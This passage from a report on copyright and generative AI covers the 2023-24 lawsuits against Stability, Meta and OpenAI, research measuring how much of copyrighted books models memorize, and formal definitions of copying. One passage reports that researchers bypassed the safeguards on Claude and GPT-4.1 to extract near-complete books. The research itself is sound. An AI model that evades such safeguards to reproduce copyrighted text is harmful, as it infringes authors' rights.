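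The same research compared the courts' decisions with the output of similarity algorithms. In Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, a musicologist noted that this comparison assumes the courts were right, which the researchers acknowledged was not ideal. A defendant can also win when the songs sound almost the same, because there is no proof of access or the shared material is unprotected. Listeners who hear a strong resemblance in such a case are not mistaken, and an algorithm would need more than sound to match every verdict.

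Courts justify the lay test by saying that it captures how ordinary audiences respond. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia question whether it does, because jurors and judges deciding infringement don't encounter works the way ordinary audiences do. People usually hear a song once or twice while doing something else, and nobody has told them that its writer is accused of copying.

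Generative models might supply some of the missing information about how common a feature is. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) proposes using them to measure how generic the elements of a work are, on the reasoning that models trained on very many works learn what those works have in common. If a model often put a cello case into stories about lonely watchmen, the shared detail in the radio play would be weaker evidence of copying and less likely to count as original expression.

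But a model might produce the cello case often because its training data contained many copies of "Night Feed". Its output would then reflect one story's popularity, not a habit shared by many writers. Researchers could test this by retraining the model without that story and checking whether the cello case appeared as often. The test would matter most in a lawsuit against the model's own developer, who could otherwise use the model's copying of a work as evidence that the work was unoriginal.

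## 2023 and 2024: The first suits over generative models

In 2023, artists and novelists began suing companies that had trained image and language models on their work. They had good evidence of actual copying, because training required the developers to copy whole works. They also argued that this copying made every output of the models unlawful, and that they therefore did not have to show that any output resembled their work. Three federal judges in northern California considered the argument between October 2023 and February 2024, and none accepted it.

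Each judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a claim early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not amount to a violation. The judges therefore assumed that the developers had copied the works as the plaintiffs described. The law firm Fenwick called the first ruling "not precedential" in *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, meaning that other judges need not follow it.

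### Pictures that matched nothing in particular

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the earliest of the three suits in January 2023. The main defendant was Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion the previous August. The artists alleged that Stability had paid an organisation called LAION to collect more than five billion images from the internet and had trained Stable Diffusion on copies of them. They also sued DeviantArt and Midjourney, which sold image generators that the artists believed ran on Stable Diffusion.

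The artists argued that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of its training images and produced new pictures by blending them, so every output was "necessarily a derivative work". But a blend of many pictures will not look exactly like any one of them, and the artists had to concede in their complaint that, in general, no output was "likely to be a close match for any specific image" in the training data.

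DeviantArt argued that the concession defeated the artists' claim, because an output cannot infringe unless it is substantially similar to the artist's work. The artists answered that they did not have to show similarity, relying on *Range Road*, a case about songs played in a jazz lounge. The Ninth Circuit had called substantial similarity irrelevant in that case because the publishers had evidence of direct copying. Stability had copied Andersen's drawings whole, and the artists thought this direct copying was enough.

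In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was unpersuaded, noting that a witness in *Range Road* had heard the protected songs performed, whereas the artists had not explained what DeviantArt had copied. He also found it implausible that every training image was under copyright, or that every output relied on images that were. Even if the artists limited their claim to outputs that drew on copyrighted images, he was "not convinced" that it could survive without something like an allegation of substantial similarity.

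The cases the artists cited supported Orrick's conclusion that a derivative work must still resemble the original or contain its protected elements. In *Jarvis v. K2* (2007), a company had worked a photographer's pictures into collage advertisements, and the Ninth Circuit described the result as quite different "though still recognizable". In a 2015 case involving Wal-Mart, a judge had written that altering a directly copied work does not excuse the copier, but the alterations there were slight. The artists also cited a passage of *Range Road* in which the Ninth Circuit had relied on *Narell*, where the defendant admitted borrowing and still won.

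Orrick nearly ended the output claim for good, but he let the artists amend it because they had alleged elsewhere in the complaint that some outputs could pass as fakes of their work. He also told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies". The artists had compared a trained model to a folder holding billions of image files. The defendants replied that no working program could hold five billion pictures, and that the artists had also described training as a mathematical process for capturing concepts.

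Andersen's claim against Stability over the training copies was the only copyright claim to survive intact. Stability denied the facts but did not argue that they would fall short of infringement if true. McKernan and Ortiz gave up their copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures. Andersen had not listed which of her registered drawings Stability used, but she said she had recognised some of them when she searched for her name on a website that lets people check the training data. Orrick thought this was enough, because LAION had gathered images on such a scale that it was reasonable to infer it had gathered hers.

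The artists' claim against Midjourney initially failed because they had not made clear whether they were suing it for training its own model, for using Stable Diffusion, or for both. Midjourney's chief executive had said that its data was "just a big scrape of the internet", which was close to an admission of copying but did not identify a particular copy that the artists could sue over.

### The same argument in two suits over books

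The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its language model LLaMA on their books. Meta moved to dismiss every claim except the one about copying the books for training. Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California granted the motion in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023), three weeks after Orrick's ruling.

The authors argued that LLaMA was itself a derivative work because it "cannot function without the expressive information extracted" from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical" because a derivative work has to recast, transform or adapt an earlier one, and he saw no way to understand LLaMA as an adaptation of any of the books.

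The authors also claimed that every output infringed and that Meta was vicariously liable for the outputs its users requested. A company is vicariously liable for other people's infringement if it could have supervised them and it profited from what they did. The claim required that someone had infringed, but the authors had not described the contents of any output.

They too cited *Range Road*. Chhabria read it as a case about unrebutted evidence. The infringing act was the performance, and the publishers had shown that the songs performed were the protected songs. If the restaurant company had offered evidence that the band played something meaningfully different, the publishers would have had to prove substantial similarity at trial. Kadrey and the others would also have to prove it for LLaMA's outputs unless they claimed that the model reproduced their books outright, so they had to allege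 it in the complaint. Chhabria let them rewrite the complaint, and according to NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors’ Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, they brought back only the claim over training.

Kadrey was also a plaintiff in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, with the writers Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden. Their complaint included almost the same sentence about every output, with OpenAI's models in place of Meta's. Like Meta, OpenAI did not ask for dismissal of the claim over training copies. This time the authors had outputs to show, because ChatGPT had accurately summarised their books when asked.

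Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled on the case in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* (2024). She first divided what a plaintiff must prove into "copying" and "unlawful appropriation", much as Frank had done in 1946. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had copied their books directly to train its models, so *Range Road* excused them from proving similarity. She replied that they had misunderstood *Range Road*. Their vicarious claim was about ChatGPT's outputs, and they had not alleged that those outputs contained direct copies of the books. They therefore had to show substantial similarity, but had not alleged that any particular output was even "similar at all".

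She did not consider whether the summaries infringed, because the authors argued that every output did and gave her no reason to examine the summaries separately. The summaries might have supported a stronger claim, since a detailed enough retelling can infringe.

### Whether an admission makes similarity redundant

The plaintiffs' argument failed in all three cases, but its starting point is sound. There are rarely witnesses when a novelist or songwriter copies, so courts infer copying from access and resemblance. When a developer's own records show that it copied a work, courts don't need resemblance to establish copying.

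The wording of the Copyright Act also helps the plaintiffs. The Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon" earlier works and does not mention similarity. Every output depends on the training works through the model's weights, so in an ordinary sense it is based on them. The plaintiffs can also argue that requiring resemblance is unfair, because a company that copies five billion pictures and blends them may escape liability when no single source is visible in the result, while one that copies a single picture and alters it slightly will lose.

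The plaintiffs are right that when a developer admits using a work, they no longer need similarity to prove that it did. But the judges were asking whether a particular output contained enough protected expression to infringe. An admission about training does not settle that question, which requires comparing the output with the work.

Stronger proof of copying does not change this. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with "Night Feed" in the data and once without, and gives both versions the same prompt and the same random choices. The first version writes about a widow who keeps renewing her late husband's library card, and the second writes about a shipwreck. This shows that the widow's story depended on "Night Feed". But the two works share only the idea of a pointless duty kept up out of grief, and anyone may use that idea.

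The words "based upon" do not support the argument, because the definition goes on to cover forms in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted", and an adaptation must keep something of the original. Chhabria quoted *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), in which the Ninth Circuit said that a derivative work must "incorporate in some form a portion of" the earlier work.

The fairness argument has more force, but it supports a claim about the training copies. A company that downloads five billion pictures has reproduced each of them, whatever its model later produces, and the owners can sue over those reproductions. The judges did not need to compare works for that claim, because the copies were complete. It went forward in all three suits without a challenge to its legal sufficiency. The defendants probably saw little point in one, since the plaintiffs had plainly described reproduction.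 The main defence, fair use, usually depends on evidence that a judge does not have so early in a case. In the suit against Meta, Chhabria did not rule on fair use until 2025.

### August 2024: the model as the copy

The artists filed a new complaint on 29 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases* (2023). They added seven more artists as plaintiffs and Runway AI as a defendant, accusing Runway of helping to train Stable Diffusion and of distributing it. They now argued that the trained model was itself a copy of their works, or a derivative work, and that anyone who distributed the model was distributing the works.

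To support this, they quoted Stability's chief executive, who had said that a two-gigabyte file could "recreate" any picture from a collection that originally took up 100,000 gigabytes. They cited academic papers in which researchers had made Stable Diffusion produce near-copies of some training images. They also submitted pictures that the companies' products had generated from prompts containing the artists' names, and set them beside the artists' own work.

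In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), Orrick let the copyright claims proceed against all four companies. He did not think the claim was defeated at such an early stage by the possibility that the works might exist in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He cited *Nimmer on Copyright* for the point that a film is still a film whether it is on videotape or disc.

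Runway objected that the artists had not identified any output that was substantially similar to one of their works. DeviantArt had won with much the same objection in 2023, but it failed this time because the artists no longer needed to show that the outputs infringed. They were using the outputs as evidence of what the model contained, in the same way that a plaintiff uses probative similarity to show what a songwriter had heard. Substantial similarity still mattered, but the comparison was now between each artist's work and whatever the model contained of it. This time the artists did allege that similarity, claiming that one version of Stable Diffusion could reproduce expression substantially similar to every one of their registered works in the training data.

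The ruling is compatible with Chhabria's because the artists made a different claim. The authors suing Meta had argued only that LLaMA could not work without their books. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion had stored their pictures and could reproduce them, which, if true, would make the model a copy in the ordinary sense.

The change of theory helped the artists most against DeviantArt. DeviantArt had not trained a model, and the artists had no examples of infringing pictures from its product, DreamUp. But DreamUp ran on Stable Diffusion, so if that model contained the works, DeviantArt had copied them by putting the model into DreamUp.

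It is much less certain that the model contains the registered works. The chief executive's remark cannot be literally true if the model was trained on all five billion images the artists describe. A two-gigabyte file has room for only about three bits per image, which is far too little to reproduce a picture. That is an average, however, and a model could keep a great deal of a few pictures and almost nothing of the rest. DeviantArt pointed out that in one of the papers, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers had tested 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images and found only 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200. The artists disputed what the sample showed, and Orrick refused to settle the matter without evidence. The study makes it plausible that the model memorised something, but it is weak support for a claim that the model holds every registered work.

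The ruling carries limited weight on the model theory. Runway had not challenged the claim over its training copies, so Orrick said he did not need to address the other theories against it. He made his remarks about mathematical representations after that. He left several questions for summary judgment, when a judge can decide claims without a trial if the evidence allows only one result. These included how Stable Diffusion works, whether it holds enough of any artist's work to infringe, and whether fair use applies.

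The artists also accused the companies of stripping signatures, watermarks and captions from their pictures, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 can forbid. Orrick permanently dismissed this claim because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to a plaintiff's work. He acknowledged that courts disagreed about whether the statute requires identical copies, and that a Texas judge had thought substantial similarity was enough.

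Copyright does not protect an artist's style, but some of the artists also sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists whose styles he said its product could produce. Orrick let the artists proceed with claims that Midjourney had falsely implied their endorsement and had profited from imitations of their work's distinctive look, though he noted that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings".

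The artists filed another version of their complaint in October 2024, according to the list of filings in The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. The two sides then began exchanging evidence, and by January 2026 the artists had far more than an admission that the companies used their pictures. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) reports that Runway had handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION data, and that Stability had supplied about 100 terabytes in more than 260,000 files without an index. The artists wanted to know which files Stability had used for which models. Stability replied that it had provided the data as it normally kept it, and that the artists had not asked for a guide in their existing requests. Even with this data, the artists could not easily show that Stability had trained a particular model on a particular picture.

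In the same filing, the artists, who hope to represent a class that may number in the millions, listed the questions they thought a court could answer for everyone at once. The first was whether the companies infringed by copying works to train their models, and none was whether outputs infringed copyright. The companies intend to oppose the class by arguing that individual issues would predominate. That objection seems weak against the training claim, since every class member has the same complaint, but stronger against the model theory if the model kept some pictures and not others.

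The artists asked in January 2026 to amend the complaint again, citing what they called new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. On 28 September, Orrick postponed the hearing on summary judgment and the proposed class to 29 September 2027, the lawsuit tracker PayAuthors reported in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the case has no trial date. In October 2023, Orrick first asked what "compressed copies" meant, and he has not yet ruled on whether Stable Diffusion contains any.

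## 2021 to 2026: Measuring what models reproduce

Nobody can read a work directly from a model's weights, so researchers test whether a model contains the work by trying to get the model to reproduce it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a text as memorized if someone could reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means. It defines extraction as a user deliberately getting the model to output such a copy. Most experiments measure extraction and treat success as evidence of memorization.

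An admission of training leaves open whether the weights kept anything, so the results matter even when a developer has made one.

### A passage of fifty tokens

The usual test splits a 100-token passage from a work, about 75 words, in half. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Older studies ran this once per passage and recorded a yes or a no. Newer ones calculate the probability of the exact continuation by running the real passage through the model and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in the continuation.

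Suppose the passage comes from "Night Feed", and the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90 per cent. The probability of generating all 50 is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 per cent, so a user would need about 194 attempts, on average, to see the passage once. At 99 per cent per token, the passage appears about 61 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per token, the chance falls to about one in a quadrillion. A model is rarely nearly certain of 50 tokens in a row of ordinary prose unless it has memorized them.

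Short phrases are much weaker evidence. A seven-token phrase is about five words long, and a model that gave each token a 50 per cent probability would produce it once in 128 attempts on average. It could easily write "closed the gate behind him" without having trained on the story. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's standard minimum for claiming extraction.

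That minimum concerns probative similarity, not how much protected expression a defendant took. Cooper and Grimmelmann point to a court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film. Another court refused to protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran the test on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers tested a passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent probability of continuing it exactly, then calculated how much of the book the extracted passages covered.

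On average, the models reproduced very little. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorized about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but the share varied greatly between books. This table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book covered by passages that the model would continue exactly with at least the stated probability.

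| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

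All three models had trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, and the smaller Pythia model memorized almost nothing of either. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book from Llama 3.1 70B. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case, and most of the 200 books were memorized about as little as *Sandman Slim*.

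Commercial products are harder to test because researchers cannot inspect the weights and developers add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025. The only text from each book that they gave the models was a short opening passage. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order.

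By that measure, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. They also recovered nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* from Claude. Most of their other attempts on books in copyright yielded 10 per cent or less, but even the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that they recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words.

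Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so their figures can't be used to rank the products. The companies have since released newer ones. The researchers also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue it.

### How long a match must be

The new novel was a control, which shows how often a test reports copying when copying is impossible. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) based their test on such comparisons in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published its training data. They matched 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training data ended.

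When the researchers asked for only ten tokens, the model correctly continued about 7.5 per cent of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8 per cent of new passages, which it could not have memorized. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. When they asked for 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single match, which the researchers traced to text that had in fact been in the training data.

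The reasoning is the same as in the cello-case example, except that the researchers could measure both rates instead of guessing them.

They also found that a model can hold traces of a text that no user will ever see. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B had not trained on, and concluded that the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of the earlier book. But only 12.3 per cent of that book lay in passages that a user would almost certainly obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts. One threshold in the study was a probability of one in 10²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, a user would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing a passage with that probability. Traces that faint may bear on whether the model is a copy of the book, but they hardly matter to a claim about the model's outputs.

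A dispute in 2026 also centred on the length of a match. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that modified versions of three commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books. Their prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages they wanted reproduced. They made 100 attempts at each passage and counted any run of five or more words that matched the book.

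Cooper published a rebuttal in September, after plaintiffs and people considering lawsuits had asked about the paper. He argued that five words were too few and that the summaries could give the model much of the answer. In his invented example, the prompt mentions Frodo, Sam and a trip down to the marsh, and a capable model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", matching eight words of a book it had never trained on. The researchers had discounted five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this would not catch words from the prompt that the model had rearranged.

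The paper's figures support much of his criticism. In the larger of its two sets of tests, 76.6 per cent of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent from runs of 50 words or more. The unmodified GPT-4o never matched more than 26 words in a row, yet it scored an average of about 7 per cent. Liu and colleagues compared their results with unrelated books, and the comparison suggests that chance explains little. But they did not repeat the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained. Only that test would show how much of the text the prompts revealed.

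Their longer matches are much better evidence. One was more than 460 words long, and runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in the GPT-4o tests. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction, but objects to treating the 85 to 90 per cent figure as if the model had produced a readable book, since the pieces came from many separate attempts and nobody could put them in order without the original.

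### Plots and characters

Exact matching cannot detect a retelling. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, they extracted none of the book by their measure. But the model wrote a scene in which a pale shape slips between the trees and Ser Waymar dies fighting the Others, as he does in the novel. The researchers often saw plot elements and character names reappear in the output of all four models, but they did not measure the frequency.

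*CopyBench* (2024) was an early benchmark, or standard set of tests, for both literal and non-literal copying by language models. It uses popular copyrighted fiction. For literal copying, it checks for near-identical text. For non-literal copying, it prompts a model to write an original story and compares the events and characters with those in an existing book. It also measures how fluently the model writes and whether it can recall facts from the books, so that developers can see whether a model that copies less is also less useful.

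A high score for non-literal copying means that the generated story shares many events or characters with the book, but those may not be protected expression. The two comedies in *Nichols* shared several main events, and Judge Hand still found no infringement. A low score can also mislead. The screenwriter who moved "Night Feed" to an aquarium changed the lion to a seal and could easily have changed every name, in which case comparing characters by name would find nothing.

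Non-literal benchmarks are also weaker evidence of actual copying, because nobody has established how many shared events are too many to be coincidence. Researchers could find out by giving the same prompts to a model that had not trained on the book and counting how many of the book's events appeared in its output. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, propose that evaluators report whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work and whether the similarity persists when the prompt changes. They regard benchmark scores as warnings that help developers reduce risk, not as findings of infringement.

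One test cannot suit every work, because copyright protects some works more broadly than others. A news report made mostly of facts has "thin" protection, so only near-identical copying infringes, and exact matching is a sensible way to look for it. A novel with developed characters has "thick" protection, which can cover a retelling in new words.

Researchers have found that image models will draw recognizable copyrighted characters in response to prompts that do not name them. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The model did not memorize these pictures, because no such picture existed, but they may still infringe the copyright in the character. A memorization test therefore can neither prove nor rule out that an output infringes.

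### Whether the weights hold a copy

The argument that a model is a copy of some of its training works grew out of earlier experiments. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed that a language model could output long passages of its training data word for word. In the 2023 image study that DeviantArt later cited against the artists, Carlini and others entered the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion, and the model produced a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training data. That year, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200.

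Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the photograph must have come from the weights, because Stable Diffusion could have answered the prompt with countless other pictures and the name in the prompt does not contain the information needed to choose that one. They liken the photograph in the model to a film on a hard drive, which the Copyright Act counts as a copy even when it is compressed. They also compare memorized works to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. Scholars only recently developed imaging techniques that let them read the scrolls, but the texts had been there all along.

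The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of argument by proposing a lawsuit against a toothpick company, on the grounds that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and translate the digits into English, you can find today's *New York Times* in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the text comes from whoever chooses how to measure the toothpick. A toothpick yields every text equally well, whereas a model will continue some texts and not others. Controls in later studies support this reply. Llama 3.1 70B easily continued *Harry Potter*, but it had almost no chance of continuing passages from novels published after its training.

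Haviv and colleagues raise a better objection. Software that opens a PDF file reproduces whatever the file contains, even for a user who knows nothing about the contents, whereas an extraction test is unreliable and often requires the researcher to supply part of the work and know what to look for. They suggest that an encrypted file is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, even though it holds the same information. Scientists can also partly reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone who has looked at it, but this does not establish that the brain contains a copy. Finally, they cite cases in which courts held that the person who presses the button, not the maker of an automated system, makes the copy.

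The objection is strong for passages that a model would take longer than the age of the universe to produce, but weak for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, since the researchers needed only a few words and some standard software to extract the book. Who prompts the model may determine who is responsible for an output, but it does not change what the weights already contain. On the present evidence, some models are copies of some books, and a plaintiff would have to prove this for each book and model.

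Cooper and Grimmelmann do not claim that every such copy infringes, since fair use might excuse it. The copy's location still matters because, as Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a company that publishes its weights may be distributing every work they contain. They assumed that people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which could mean a million distributed copies of *Harry Potter*. A German court has already accepted the argument in a case about memorized song lyrics.

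### A model that never trained on the work

The experiments with controls keep the model the same and change the text. Computer scientists have also tried the reverse, defining copying by comparison with a model that never trained on the work. The safeguard that Chiba-Okabe examined works this way. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak call it near access-freeness and model it on access and substantial similarity. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model answers prompt x with output y, and let safe(y | x) be the same probability for a model trained without a particular protected work. The first model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt and every output,

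p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x)

If k is 10, training on "Night Feed" can make any output at most 1,024 times as likely. If a model trained without the story would produce a certain passage from it once in a quadrillion attempts, the model trained on it would produce that passage at most about once in a trillion. The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs that are substantially similar to the story.

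Developers can build such a model by training two models on separate parts of the data and combining them. If no work appears in both parts, at least one of them has never trained on "Night Feed". For each prompt, k depends on how much the two models disagree. If their probability distributions over answers overlap by half, k is at most 1, so training on the story can at most double the probability of any answer.

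The limit applies to one answer at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can still let a user recover protected text by asking a series of questions and collecting a little from each answer. He also proved that, with some training procedures, the main method of building these models produces one that outputs a training work word for word after a single prompt describing only the work's ideas. The proofs show what the definition allows, but real models built this way might never fail like this. Cohen thinks the method may be useful in many ordinary settings.

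Cohen based his own definition on clean-room design, in which engineers write a product without seeing the original, much as Altai's programmers rewrote its stolen code. He imagines a user working with a model trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. If that user's probability of copying the work is at most β, it must be at most κ with the real model. To protect users who do nothing to cause copying, a developer might promise, for example, that anyone with less than a one-in-a-million chance of copying in the clean room has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance with the real product.

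He proved that developers can keep such a promise by using differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single item has much effect on the model. The proof requires that the training data contain no more than one item derived from any protected work. This condition is hard to meet with web data, where popular works appear many times in reviews, quotations and pirated copies. A developer would have to know which files derive from which works.

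Other methods begin with an output and look for the training works behind it. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, totalling more than eight trillion tokens, for the passages they had extracted. They found no match in either collection for about 61 per cent of the passages, or for 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words. But 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. They concluded that the developers had probably trained on whole books, not just excerpts posted online. These findings are reasonable circumstantial evidence of access, although a search for exact matches misses altered excerpts and pages outside the two collections.

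A search can show where a text exists, but not which copy of it affected the weights. Cohen describes a more formal approach by Roi Livni and colleagues, who define when an algorithm need not credit one of its inputs. By their definition, a differentially private algorithm never has to credit any of its inputs. That may be right for each work individually, since removing it would change the result very little, but it also means that a differentially private model built entirely from other people's books would not have to credit any of their authors.

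### A shared idea, a famous line and a pasted page

Three cases test these methods. In one, a model trained on "Night Feed" writes the story of the widow and the library card, which shares only an idea with the original. An extraction test correctly finds nothing. Near access-freeness is stricter than the law here, because it limits every output, including those that share only an idea. If the model had learned the idea mainly from "Night Feed", the widow's story might exceed the limit. Cohen's definition avoids this problem by counting only substantially similar outputs as copies, but it leaves courts to decide what is substantially similar. A method that measures influence might correctly identify "Night Feed" as a source of the widow's story, and a court could easily misread that as proof of infringement.

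If the last line of "Night Feed" had appeared on thousands of websites and greeting cards, a model could repeat it without having trained on the story itself. When Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developers had not used whole copyrighted books, the only passages they could extract from one Books3 title were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. An exact match is still strong evidence of memorization in such a case, but it does not show that the model learned the words from the plaintiff's book.

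The definitions also differ on a line from the story that greeting cards quote. If a developer removes only the story from the training data, the comparison model will still learn the line from the cards, so the real model can repeat it freely and remain near access-free. Cohen's clean room also excludes the cards, because they derive from the story. His approach fits copyright law better, judging by Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's criticism of near access-freeness. They point out that a copyist has no defence merely because he would otherwise have copied the same words from somewhere else.

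A user may paste a page of "Night Feed" into a chatbot and ask the model to repeat it. The output matches the story exactly, and a search of the training data would find the story there, but the words came from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 3,000 texts that a model had trained on and 3,000 that it had not. The model repeated both kinds equally well, so repeating a text was not evidence of memorization. Near access-freeness leads to the same conclusion, because a model trained without the story would repeat the page too. Cohen's definition does not protect this user, who would have copied the page in the clean room as well.

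Most prompts contain less than a whole page. A user might supply the characters, the setting and a detailed outline, and the model might add sentences that match the original. To find out where those sentences came from, a researcher could write an equally detailed outline of a story published after the model's training and see how closely the model's output matches that story.

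## 2025 and 2026: Rulings on the copies made for training

A claim over copies made for training does not depend on the model's output. The usual defence is fair use, which no American court had applied to AI training until a February 2025 ruling about a search engine for lawyers. The judge also had to decide whether any of the training material had been copied, which developers of generative models often do not dispute.

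### Twenty-five thousand memos

Westlaw is a database of court opinions and other legal material that lawyers pay to search. Editors at its owner, Thomson Reuters, write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. The headnotes appear above the opinion, and each links to the passage it summarises. Nobody holds copyright in the opinions, but Thomson Reuters has registered its copyright in the headnotes and in the Key Number System, which sorts the headnotes by subject.

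Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after entering an IBM competition. They wanted a program that would answer legal questions in plain language, without the keyword searches lawyers were used to. According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the program answered each question with passages from about ten million opinions that Ross was free to search. It was not a generative model and wrote nothing of its own.

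The program needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then paid LegalEase Solutions for about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, although LegalEase had told them not to copy headnotes verbatim. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the memos drew on the editors' links as well as their wording.

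Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its platform the next year because of the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

### Which headnotes Ross had copied

In 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of the issues before him in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. In 2023 he had left much of the case to a jury, and he now wrote that he had been wrong.

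Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes but asked Bibas to rule without a trial on only two batches. Bibas had ordered Ross to list the headnotes that quoted opinions word for word or nearly so. One batch consisted of 5,367 headnotes that Ross had left off the list, and Thomson Reuters argued that by omitting them Ross had admitted they were protectable. Bibas replied that even if Ross had admitted this, it had not admitted that the memo questions copied them, and he left that batch for trial.

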